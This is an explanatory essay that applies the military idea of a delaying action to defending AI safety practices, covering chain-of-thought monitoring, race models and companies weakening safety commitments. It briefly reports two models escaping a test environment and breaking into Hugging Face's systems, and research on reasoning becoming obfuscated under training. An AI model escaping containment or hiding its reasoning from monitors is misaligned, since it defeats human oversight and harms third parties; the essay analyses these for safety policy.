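# Delaying actions in AI safety: when to defend a practice that will probably be abandoned

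## What a delaying action is, and how the idea entered AI safety

A delaying action is a military operation in which an outmatched force gives up ground slowly, fighting as it goes, to give others time to act. Commanders who order one usually expect to lose the ground, and they judge the operation by the hours or days it gains.

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including harm from systems that their developers cannot control. Much of today's protection consists of safety practices, which are things AI developers do or avoid doing to reduce risk, whether or not a rule requires them. Some developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. Some try to keep a model's chain of thought (the text it writes before its answer) readable, so that people can check it for signs of bad intent. These practices can cost money or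 reduce performance, and competing companies have reasons to drop them. In AI safety, a delaying action is the defence of a practice that its defenders expect to lose, with the aim of gaining time for a stated purpose. The purpose might be a research result, a law or an institution that can protect against the same risks once the practice is gone.

Military doctrine defines a delaying action much more strictly than the description above, which can sound like general advice to keep fighting. This strictness makes the idea useful to anyone deciding where to put their effort.

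### The doctrine

*FM 3-90 Tactics* (2023), the U.S. Army's current tactics manual, describes a delay as an operation in which a force under pressure "trades space for time". The force slows the attacker and does as much damage as it can without becoming "decisively engaged", meaning so fully committed that it can no longer manoeuvre or get away. Gaining time normally takes priority over doing damage.

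An advancing army moves in formations suited to movement. To attack a defended position, it has to stop, spread out and organise an assault, which takes time. The delaying force occupies a position where it threatens serious resistance, makes the attacker prepare a full assault, and leaves before the attacker has gathered enough strength to pin it down. It then repeats this further back. The more ground the force has behind it, the lower its risk and the better its chance of success. When there are enough troops, the U.S. Army prefers to split them into two parts that take turns, one fighting while the other prepares the next position to the rear.

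Several other operations resemble a delaying action. The Army groups the delay with the withdrawal and the retirement under the heading of "retrograde", an organised movement away from the enemy, and an older American manual chapter, *Retrograde Movements*, covers the same three. In a withdrawal, a force breaks contact with the enemy and leaves. In a retirement, the force is already out of contact and is moving to its next task. A delaying force has to stay in contact, because the attacker will slow down only if obstructed. A force in an ordinary defence also stays in contact and may gain time, but its commander hopes to defeat the attack. In a last stand, the defenders have no planned exit or no longer mean to use it.

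A delay is not always clearly distinct from a last stand, because a delaying unit may have to give up its freedom to leave. A commander may draw a "delay line", which the enemy must not cross before a set time or event, and the unit behind it may have to accept decisive engagement to hold it. The manual gives the example of a line that troops hold until engineers have finished building obstacles further back. But the commander has to order this deliberately, accept a high risk, and set the point at which the obligation ends.

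A delay differs from a slow defeat mostly in its preparation. Commanders first set a purpose and a duration, usually based on another unit's work. For example, the delaying force may need to hold until the positions behind it are ready. Leaders tell the troops both, partly for morale, since soldiers may mistake any movement to the rear for a defeat.

In a delay, commanders give a higher priority to preparing the next positions than they do in other kinds of defence, and put correspondingly less effort into fortifying and stocking the position they are about to leave. Crews learn their routes to the rear in advance.

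To stay free to move, a delaying force has to decide early when it will leave. Commanders set "displacement criteria", the events or times at which a unit leaves its position. Their staffs work these out by comparing how fast the enemy can close in with how fast their own troops can reach the next position. Commanders also try not to commit their reserves at the start, because they may need them later to pull out a unit that gets stuck.

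The U.S. Army recognises four ways a delaying action can end: the delaying force passes back through another force that is already defending; it reaches ground good enough to hold and defends it; the attack runs out of strength; or the delaying force goes over to the attack. The senior commander plans for whichever ending is expected, and this affects what the force should save along the way. A commander who expects to counterattack, for instance, conserves resources for it.

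According to the Modern War Institute's *No Retreat*, the long American history of retreats includes some that gained time or space and others that reflected strategic defeat. It can be hard to tell which kind a retreat was, even decades later.

### Korea, July 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950 and took Seoul, the capital, three days later. The South Korean army had 95,000 men on the day of the invasion but could account for only 22,000 at the end of the month, according to William J. Webb's campaign history for the U.S. Army's Center of Military History. On 30 June General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in the Far East, ordered the 24th Infantry Division over from Japan. About 500 men were to fly ahead and start delaying the North Korean advance at once.

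These men, known as Task Force Smith after their commander, met two North Korean regiments and thirty-three tanks near Osan on 5 July. They had no tanks and no effective anti-tank weapons. The North Koreans overran them, and the next day Smith could assemble only 250 of them. The rest of the division arrived in pieces and fought at one town after another on the road south to Taejon, a communications centre 100 miles below Seoul. Roy Appleman, the Army's official historian, writes in *South to the Naktong, North to the Yalu* that after the fighting on the Kum River, just north of the city, each of the division's three regiments could muster little more than a battalion.

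A decision on 18 July best illustrates the doctrine. Major General William Dean, the division's commander, planned to leave Taejon the next day. That morning a fresh division, the 1st Cavalry, began landing on the southeast coast. General Walton Walker, who commanded all American ground troops in Korea, flew to Taejon before noon. He wanted two days to bring the 1st Cavalry forward, either to help hold the city or to take position in the mountain passes behind it. He told Dean to abandon Taejon sooner if necessary and promised to back that judgement. Dean delayed the departure by 24 hours.

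This order is close to a model for a delay. The time of withdrawal depended on another unit's movement, and the commander on the spot could leave early. A regiment was also on the road to the rear, with engineers ready to blow up the tunnels. The U.S. Army's *An Arrogant Display of Strength* describes Dean as setting up a "last ditch" defence at Taejon. Appleman flatly rejects that reading, and his evidence is better, because Dean had fixed a date for leaving and would be unlikely to do so if he planned a last stand.

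The extra day still went badly. Dean transferred the company scouting his southern flank to one of the regiments, and it was then ordered into the city, so the division could no longer see what was approaching from the south. Dean later considered this one of his most serious errors at Taejon. On the afternoon of 19 July, a battalion commander recommended leaving that night, but his superior thought they could keep the enemy out for another day. At about ten that evening, the battalion commander heard tanks on his flank and again recommended leaving. By three the next morning, North Korean troops had blocked the road to the south, and a jeep had been ambushed on the road to the east, which was the way out. Dean apparently never heard about the roadblock, and he thought a few infiltrators had carried out the ambush.

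Taejon fell on 20 July. Raymond Longabaugh (2014), in *Task Force Smith and the 24th Infantry Division in Korea, July 1950*, a monograph for the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, reports that in sixteen days of fighting the division retreated nearly 150 kilometres and suffered more than 3,600 casualties, a loss rate of about 30 per cent. The division also lost nearly all of its heavy weapons, three regimental commanders and Dean.

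The delay gave the 1st Cavalry time to land behind the division and Walker time to assemble a defence. He had calculated that, if he had to fall back behind the Naktong River, he could hold there until he had enough troops and equipment to attack. The 24th had reached its final defensive position by early August, according to a battle study by Army students supervised by the Combat Studies Institute. By September, American and South Korean forces were holding the North Koreans at the Pusan Perimeter, the line around the last major port. MacArthur called the division's delaying action a great strategic victory.

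Longabaugh disagrees, arguing that the perimeter held "despite, not because of" what the 24th did. He gives more weight to air attacks on the advancing North Koreans, their weak logistics, the South Korean navy's interception of a commando raid aimed at Pusan's docks, and the delaying actions that South Korean divisions fought in the centre of the country. He faults MacArthur and Walker for using units they knew were unready as if they were ready, and Dean for a plan that relied largely on the North Koreans running at the sight of American troops. He argues that a better-handled division could have gained at least as much time with far fewer losses.

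The casualty figures are hard to dispute. The claim about Pusan is harder to establish, since nobody can know what would have happened that July without the 24th Division. Longabaugh includes delaying actions by other troops among the things that saved the port, and his criticism is limited to how one division fought its delay and how much credit it deserves. His finding is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the example, because it separates the number of days gained from the good those days did, which defenders of a doomed position tend to treat as the same thing.

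### Steps, results and a line in the sand

The idea came into AI safety through an argument about training methods.

Developers train many AI models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer chooses what to score. Outcome-based training scores the result, so a model solving a mathematics problem receives its reward if the final number is right, however it got there. Process-based training scores the steps, so a correct answer reached through bad reasoning receives a lower reward.

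Safety researchers liked the second method because a model rewarded only for results may settle on strategies that people cannot follow or would never approve. Such strategies have less chance of taking hold if people must approve each step. In a statement of its core views on safety, Anthropic described process-oriented learning as perhaps "the most promising path" to safe and transparent systems. Researchers at DeepMind made a related case in 2022. In one of their experiments with school mathematics problems, adding a reward for the final answer reduced the number of wrong answers but slightly increased the errors in the working, though that increase was not statistically significant. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI reported that the safer method also performed better in mathematics, so developers did not have to trade performance for safety. They did not know whether this would hold in other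 fields.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, came next. Their developers got large gains from rewarding checkable results, and any earlier preference for grading steps did not stop anyone from doing so. TechTalks' *What is next in reinforcement learning for LLMs?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as central to this generation of models.

In July 2025 researchers from several organisations published a position paper recommending that developers consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter offered the history of process-based training as a warning. A couple of years earlier, the commenter wrote, the consensus in the safety community had favoured rewarding steps over results. That preference faded once rewarding results worked better and did not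 (yet) produce the opaque reasoning that people had feared. The commenter called the preference "a line of some kind", though never "a hard red line", and said that developers had crossed it.

The commenter concluded that developers will be under strong pressure to cross a safety line if crossing it matters for capability, poses no serious and immediate danger, or both, and that people should consider this when choosing which lines to rally behind. Developers would probably abandon a rule against training on the chain of thought too, as soon as such training became substantially useful. The commenter thought the position paper avoided this problem by asking developers to weigh a cost instead of announcing a prohibition, and considered its advice sound for the time being. The commenter also wanted if-then commitments (promises to apply a safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability)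 to include legitimate ways of changing them, but admitted that this would weaken the commitments.

A researcher disputed this history in a reply, recalling that many people at OpenAI had explicitly favoured rewarding results for safety reasons, because training puts less pressure on a model to make its chain of thought look good if nobody grades it. At Google DeepMind, perhaps five to ten of the thousands of employees had been keen on the process-based method for safety reasons. Anthropic might be an exception, given its published statement, but the researcher doubted that the idea had been central there. The researcher therefore thought it was wrong to talk of a line, except in a trivial sense. The researcher still favoured process-based training, had recently published an experimental paper on it, and thought the choice mattered most for long tasks with no clear test of success, where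 it was not yet settled. The researcher roughly agreed with the first commenter's practical conclusions.

A third participant, much like the second, remembered that some safety people had tried to hold the line but most had not, and that the idea had never had as much agreement behind it as the new paper on monitoring. This participant still thought lines were worth defending "even if they get blown past", as long as the defence did not come at the expense of a better strategy, and gave a "fighting retreat" as an example.

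The published statements are real and came from three of the leading laboratories. But a research team does not commit itself to a method by calling it promising, much less commit its company. The contrary evidence is thin, since it consists of two people's recollections of what colleagues thought, although at least one of them had worked on the subject. The fairest reading is that researchers had published a preference that no company had committed to following. If so, the episode is good evidence that safety-minded research preferences give way when a rival method performs better, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a practice that companies have openly agreed to keep.

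The reply also shows that two groups of safety-minded people wanted opposite things. One wanted to grade the reasoning to keep it sound, while the other wanted to leave it ungraded to keep it honest. Even the second approach can fail, since *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on outputs alone can still make the reasoning less revealing. It therefore helps to check whether a practice protects what it is meant to protect before defending it.

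The third participant's advice covers only half of a delaying action. It includes a test for whether to fight at all, namely whether the defence displaces something better, but it lacks a purpose for the time gained, a position to fall back to and an end point. Another participant came closer to supplying the purpose, arguing that it would be a very big deal merely to delay the loss of readable reasoning until AI systems could safely do large parts of safety research themselves. Walker's two days at Taejon had the same form, with one position to be held until something else arrived.

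### Where the analogy fails

An attacking army wants the defenders gone, but a rival AI company mostly wants speed, performance and customers. If it abandons a safety practice, it usually does so because the practice hinders those goals, and it might happily keep the practice if everyone else did. Researchers at competing companies can even sign the same paper supporting a practice. So a defender of a practice can persuade, bargain and share the burden, which Dean could not do, and has no sensible use for the part of the doctrine about inflicting maximum damage.

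Applying the part about concealment to AI policy needs even more care. A commander who means to withdraw hides the plan, because an enemy who notices will try to turn the withdrawal into a rout. Defenders of an AI safety practice have a somewhat similar reason for concealment, since a developer who hears that even they expect the practice to be abandoned has one more reason to drop it early. But regulators, colleagues and members of the public, who are not enemies either, are relying on the practice, and a defender who hides that expectation misleads them too.

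The military analogy is also imperfect because a developer can resume an abandoned practice in its next training run if the incentives have changed, while an army has to fight to retake lost ground. Something similar may be happening with the method the commenters were arguing about. In December 2025, TechTalks reported that researchers were running into the limits of rewarding final answers alone and were turning to approaches that resemble older ideas. Their motive is performance, so this does not restore a safety norm, and they could drop the technique again for the same reason. The third participant in the 2025 discussion also thought that mixing the two kinds of reward would be bad. Still, a practice lost this year may return later, so less is lost by giving it up in an orderly way.

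The most troublesome difference from the military case is that the defender may also be a competitor. An AI company can argue publicly for a practice while competing with the companies it is asking to keep it. If it keeps the practice alone, it bears the burden and may fall behind. If it urges restraint on others while quietly relaxing its own, it gains an advantage. Its researchers may be sincere even though its commercial interest pulls the other way, and an outsider will have trouble telling which of the two is behind its arguments. Funders and campaigners have less of this conflict of interest, but they do not control the training runs.

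Companies that keep a safety practice also have no common commander. In the U.S. Army, a higher commander must approve any retrograde operation, and the commander of a delay decides how much risk each unit should accept. Adjacent units coordinate their moves, because one that falls back too quickly opens a gap that lets the enemy get around its neighbours. The companies face a similar problem, because the first to drop the practice raises the pressure on all the others.

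A staff officer planning a delay can estimate the enemy's speed from the terrain and use it to work out when to leave, but someone defending a safety practice has no comparable way to estimate when to give it up. Participants in the 2025 discussion could not agree on whether the previous line of defense had existed, let alone how long it had held.

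## Judging whether a practice will be abandoned, and how soon

Anyone defending a safety practice needs an estimate, even a poor one, of how long it will last, because a two-year plan makes little sense if developers will drop the practice within months. The useful quantity to estimate is the hazard rate, the chance that developers will abandon the practice in a given month if they have kept it until then. Nobody can measure this rate directly, so a forecaster has to start from developers' reasons for dropping the practice and then look for signs that they are doing so.

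### The incentive to drop it

The best-known account of the pressure is the short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

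Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so every team settles at

*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, safety settles at one half and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams it ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five.

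For a forecaster, the most important parameter is μ, which measures how much capability matters in the race relative to skimping on safety. The smaller μ is, the more likely a team is to win by skimping. Safety researchers' preference for grading a model's reasoning steps faded in much the same way, once rewarding its final results worked better. So the first thing to find out is how much speed or performance a developer would gain by dropping the practice now.

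Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, because weak teams then know they need to gamble. Published test scores supply some of that knowledge. The result does not cover knowledge of rivals' precautions, so it is not an argument against publishing information about precautions.

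Armstrong and colleagues model a ratchet in which each team reduces its safety a little in response to the others, but they calculate only where the ratchet stops. A forecaster can use the model to predict the direction of the pressure on a practice, but not when the practice will be abandoned.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people run a similar race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each player played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything.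 The chance of that loss rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players with a 90 per cent ceiling were no more careful than players with a 60 per cent ceiling, and both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time (Cohen's *d* = 0.03). A gambling task that measured appetite for risk did not predict players' choices either. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a small to moderate difference (*d* of about 0.3).

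The findings that bear on AI came from exploring the data afterwards. Players whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about twice the odds of choosing it themselves. In a model that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about a third higher, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe, and the result was significant in only one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

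The participants were also strangers playing for £2 who risked only their own winnings, whereas companies' mistakes would harm other people. The experiment gives a forecaster some reason to raise the hazard rate after a rival abandons the practice, but very little reason to track which company is behind.

### The routes by which practices go

A developer can announce that it has ended a practice, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Open repeal is easy to date, but other ways of ending a practice leave more room for argument. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, has collected examples of several of these. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts them into cases of evading, ignoring and changing the rules.

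Some commitments state conditions under which a developer may drop them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that gives its author's personal views, says Anthropic's policy had always warned that the company might revise away key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Under an exception like this, a practice is secure only as long as every rival the company takes seriously keeps to a similar one. If five such rivals each have an independent 3 per cent chance of abandoning the practice in a given month, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one will do so that month.

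A developer can also keep a rule and change what triggers it. OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models into risk levels and attaches safeguards to each level. In February 2026 the company released a coding model. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the accompanying safety report, described this as OpenAI's first launch at the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that this level required against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, an ability its tests had not found in this model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, a California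 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found no ambiguity.

Under OpenAI's disputed reading of the text, the safeguards applied only if two conditions were both met. The company also said it had no definitive way to test for the second, long-range autonomy. A safeguard that depends on a test nobody can run reliably is weak, even though it remains in the written policy.

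The same framework later showed that a threshold can hold. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought these models had reached it. The founder of the Midas Project agreed, but noted that the definition mentions software flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room for dispute. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached the level and promised a technical report.

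In August, OpenAI placed an unreleased model called Astra, which it said had no part in the break-in, at the Critical level. It then paused some development for two weeks, its first such pause for safety reasons (Fortune, 2026). On the day it disclosed this, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rewrite can make a rule stricter, but a forecaster should still record this episode as a survival and assume a higher hazard rate until the new text appears.

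Companies also sometimes plainly break their own rules. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger risk when it acts on its own, as coding models do.

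Google's case shows how easily a breach could escape notice. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had run extra evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think's users had been using an unannounced model for seven days, which is plausible but unconfirmed. In 2025 Google had answered a similar complaint, about a late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by saying that it was fulfilling its public commitments (Fortune, 2025). If the test score had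 risen less, outsiders might never have asked about Deep Think. Developers may also miss a breach themselves, for example when a training run accidentally grades reasoning that they meant to leave ungraded.

The Midas Project's list can't be used to estimate how often companies break their promises, because a watchdog picks cases that look bad and the list leaves out the promises that the same companies kept in the same months. It does show that OpenAI, Google and xAI all denied breaking a rule, so a forecaster who waits for a company to admit that it has abandoned a practice will usually be late.

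### Drift

A practice can also decay without anyone deciding to end it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this the normalization of deviance, in which people depart from a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the departure becomes normal. Vaughan developed the idea from studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. By the night before the disaster, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that a launch would be unsafe, whereas earlier those who wanted to fly had to prove that it would be safe.

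*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting in the same way, through four mechanisms: pressure to ship, false assurance from past success, internal divisions that keep safety information from the people who decide, and oversight that loses its independence. Its other cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where operators had grown used to improvising around small faults, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification that the American regulator nominally oversaw, and the paper argues that the same arrangement exists at AI companies that test their own models against their own rules.

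The parallels are hard to interpret, partly because almost any company with a deadline shows some of the four mechanisms. Barkett and colleagues chose three thoroughly investigated disasters, so their cases leave out organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves. They concede that "consistency is not proof", since resignations and policy revisions would also occur in organisations that were learning under difficult conditions.

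It does offer a test. If companies are learning, their policy revisions should follow new safety information, whereas if they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events and become more permissive. Anthropic's repeal looks like normalizing deviance, because its chief scientist explained it to *TIME* by saying that competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI's rewrite looks more like learning because it followed a security incident, but it also came just as a threshold had begun to slow the company's development.

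Checking whether a revised safety framework permits something the old one prohibited is more useful than looking at when the revision was made. Companies revise these frameworks often. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, or a revision about every eight months. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Rivals release models so often that nearly every revision will fall close to a release. A more capable model both increases competition and provides new information about safety, so a revision made around that time could be a response to either.

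When a company abandons a practice gradually, there is no definite end date, so the forecaster has to choose one. For a promise to publish evaluations before release, that might be the first quarter in which the company does so for fewer than half of its major releases.

### What compliance scores and disputes reveal

How firmly companies held a practice to begin with should affect the estimate. The fullest evidence concerns the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House, 15 in 2023 and Apple in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They initially agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores,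 and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average company scored 52 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the highest score, 83 per cent, and Apple had the lowest, 13 per cent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. But every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. This contrast fits the race model, in which the precautions that survive are those that put a company at little competitive disadvantage.

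These scores measure what companies disclosed, and their conduct may be better or worse. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Scores can also be too high. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, and all 16 companies received a point for sharing information because they belonged to a government consortium. The study also scored companies at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether they were becoming more or less careful, or whether they would have done the same things without promising anything.

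More disclosure might not fix this. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that transparency is much less effective when a company writes the standard, runs the test and interprets the result, because there is no outside overseer to use what the company discloses. Rost was the only rater and presents the paper's patterns as hypotheses, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex fits the description well.

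Scholars of international relations have studied how rules break down among states, which also lack a strong common enforcer. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), argue that norms degenerate when some actors violate them, others fail to punish the violations, and more actors follow. The reaction to a breach therefore matters as much to a forecaster as the breach itself. If xAI exceeds its own limit and loses no customers, contracts or staff over it, other companies learn that a breach can go unpunished.

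Open argument about a norm is a less reliable warning that it will be abandoned. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), by Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, distinguishes disputes over whether a norm applies to a particular case from disputes over whether it is valid. Disputes about application can leave a norm intact or even strengthen it, because both sides accept the norm and clarify what it requires. Widespread challenges to its validity are much more dangerous to it. OpenAI's quarrel with the Midas Project was about application, since the company accepted that its framework bound it. Anthropic raised a question of validity when it argued that it could not bind itself alone, because it was disputing whether a one-sided pledge should exist.

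At AI companies, however, arguments about how a practice applies are unlikely to strengthen it if the company suspected of violating it always decides them. When a government makes a weak excuse, other governments may reject it, but no independent body settles a dispute over an AI company's framework before the model ships.

### From signs to a range

The first step is to define what counts as abandonment, and by whom, because the definition can change the estimate several-fold. Commitments to pause development give a rough example. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for a July 2026 index judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated theirs. If the count starts at the Seoul summit of May 2024, where the major American developers promised to maintain their safety frameworks, the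 four companies had at most 26 months each, or 104 company-months in total, before weakening or eliminating their commitments. Four events in that time give a rate of about 4 per cent per company per month. Counting only Anthropic's outright repeal gives about 1 per cent. With so few events, the 4 per cent estimate is also imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent.

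The table converts those rates into lifetimes, assuming the rate stays constant. If the monthly rate is *h*, the chance that a practice survives *t* months is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

| Hazard rate per month | In force after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 79% | 69 months |
| 4% | 78% | 61% | 38% | 17 months |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 7 months |

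A second way to estimate the hazard rate is to start from the occasions on which a practice could be removed. A company that revises its framework every eight months has about a 13 per cent chance of revising it in any month. If one revision in five would remove the practice, the hazard rate from open repeal is a little under 3 per cent a month. Breach and drift add to that rate. If the two methods give very different estimates, the range should cover both.

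The forecaster then adjusts the range for signs that the practice will be dropped or kept. The range should go up if dropping the practice would bring a large gain, if a rival has broken it without being punished, if nobody can test whether its trigger has been met, or if its validity is under attack. It should go down if the practice is little burden or visibly benefits customers. A legal duty should also lower it, but only if the law covers the practice itself. Gallagher notes that Anthropic met SB 53 with a separate and much thinner document, which left its detailed policy voluntary. There is no research on how large these adjustments should be. Doubling both ends of the range after a major rival drops the practice is a defensible guess, and recording the reason makes it possible to correct the guess later.

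The risk of abandonment also tends to be concentrated around a model launch or the day a threshold first binds. Suppose the monthly risk is 2 per cent in ten ordinary months and 20 per cent in two critical ones. The practice then has a 52 per cent chance of lasting the year, compared with 78 per cent if every month were ordinary. An unnoticed breach may also have ended the practice already. If the chance of that is one in five, every survival figure falls by a fifth.

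Forecasts made this way will often be wrong. The companies watch one another, so one retreat may have prompted the other three, and the true uncertainty is wider than the calculation implies. The estimated rate may be too low because silent breaches are never counted, or too high if only the companies that gave way are counted. A practice that has survived several hard tests is probably more durable than average, but a new training method can suddenly make it worth dropping, so age is an unreliable guide. Campaigners who have spent years on a practice may want to believe that it will last, and a company that is tired of maintaining it may be too ready to predict its end. Publishing a forecast can also lead developers who read it to abandon the practice sooner.

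## Deciding what the time is for

To decide whether to defend a practice that will probably last about 17 months, the defender needs to know what is supposed to happen in that time, as Dean did at Taejon. Usually a replacement is supposed to arrive, such as a research result, law or institution that will take over the practice's protective role. The time may also help less directly, by producing evidence strong enough to make developers or governments protect people in some other way.

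A plan to defend a practice should name its replacement, give a date for it and list the people working on it. Defenders who have not named the replacement cannot tell when it has arrived, and may go on defending the practice out of habit. Without a date, they cannot judge whether the practice is likely to last until the replacement arrives. If nobody is working on the replacement, extra months do not bring it closer. The practice still provides some protection during those months, which may be reason enough to defend it, but the defenders then have no date on which to stop.

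Plans often fail because they take too long. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects AI to automate much of AI research in 2027 and argues that most non-technical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off within six to twelve months. The forecast may be wrong, but a one-year delay still can't be meant for a project that needs five years.

### Research, law and evidence

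It is easy to count research as finished too early, because papers appear long before working safeguards. Suppose a developer keeps its models' reasoning readable until researchers can detect dishonesty from a model's internal numbers. The new method could reasonably count as ready once the developer uses it routinely and it catches what readers of the reasoning catch, on the newest models, including some deliberately trained to hide misbehaviour. Keeping the reasoning readable speeds up this work, because researchers can compare what the method detects with what the model wrote. A promise to pause helps research much less unless the company does pause and moves staff and computers to safety work during the pause.

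A law can replace the practice once it applies to the developers concerned, covers the same conduct, and gives some authority the power to check and punish. This may be years after the legislature votes for it. Defending the practice can speed up legislation, since legislators can see that the practice works and what it costs, and some have already modelled laws on company frameworks. It can also delay legislation if they conclude that companies are managing well enough without it.

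Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is trying to use voluntary practice to promote legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for an American law and presents several of Anthropic's own actions as first steps towards following them. The company had already committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and a White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. That sequence fits Amodei's view that responsible companies lead others to follow their example, though he has an interest in believing this and the government may have had its own reasons.

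Of the three, evidence is the hardest to put a date on. It has arrived once it changes what a particular decision-maker does, so it helps to ask that person beforehand what would convince them. Jurkovic gives an unusually specific answer for the federal government, saying that lobbying it for a pause becomes promising if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in happens within six months. Defenders of a practice can't control when such an incident happens, and wouldn't want one. But testing models, reading their reasoning and reporting incidents all produce evidence in the ordinary course of work, which is one of the better reasons for keeping these practices.

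Evidence can also arrive just after a practice is abandoned. In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recent months had convinced him that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. Anthropic might not have used the pledge even if it had survived, since in November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

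### Early months and late months

Safety work can be worth far more in some months than in others. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main reasons in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a short essay from July 2014 on when people should work on risks that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future.

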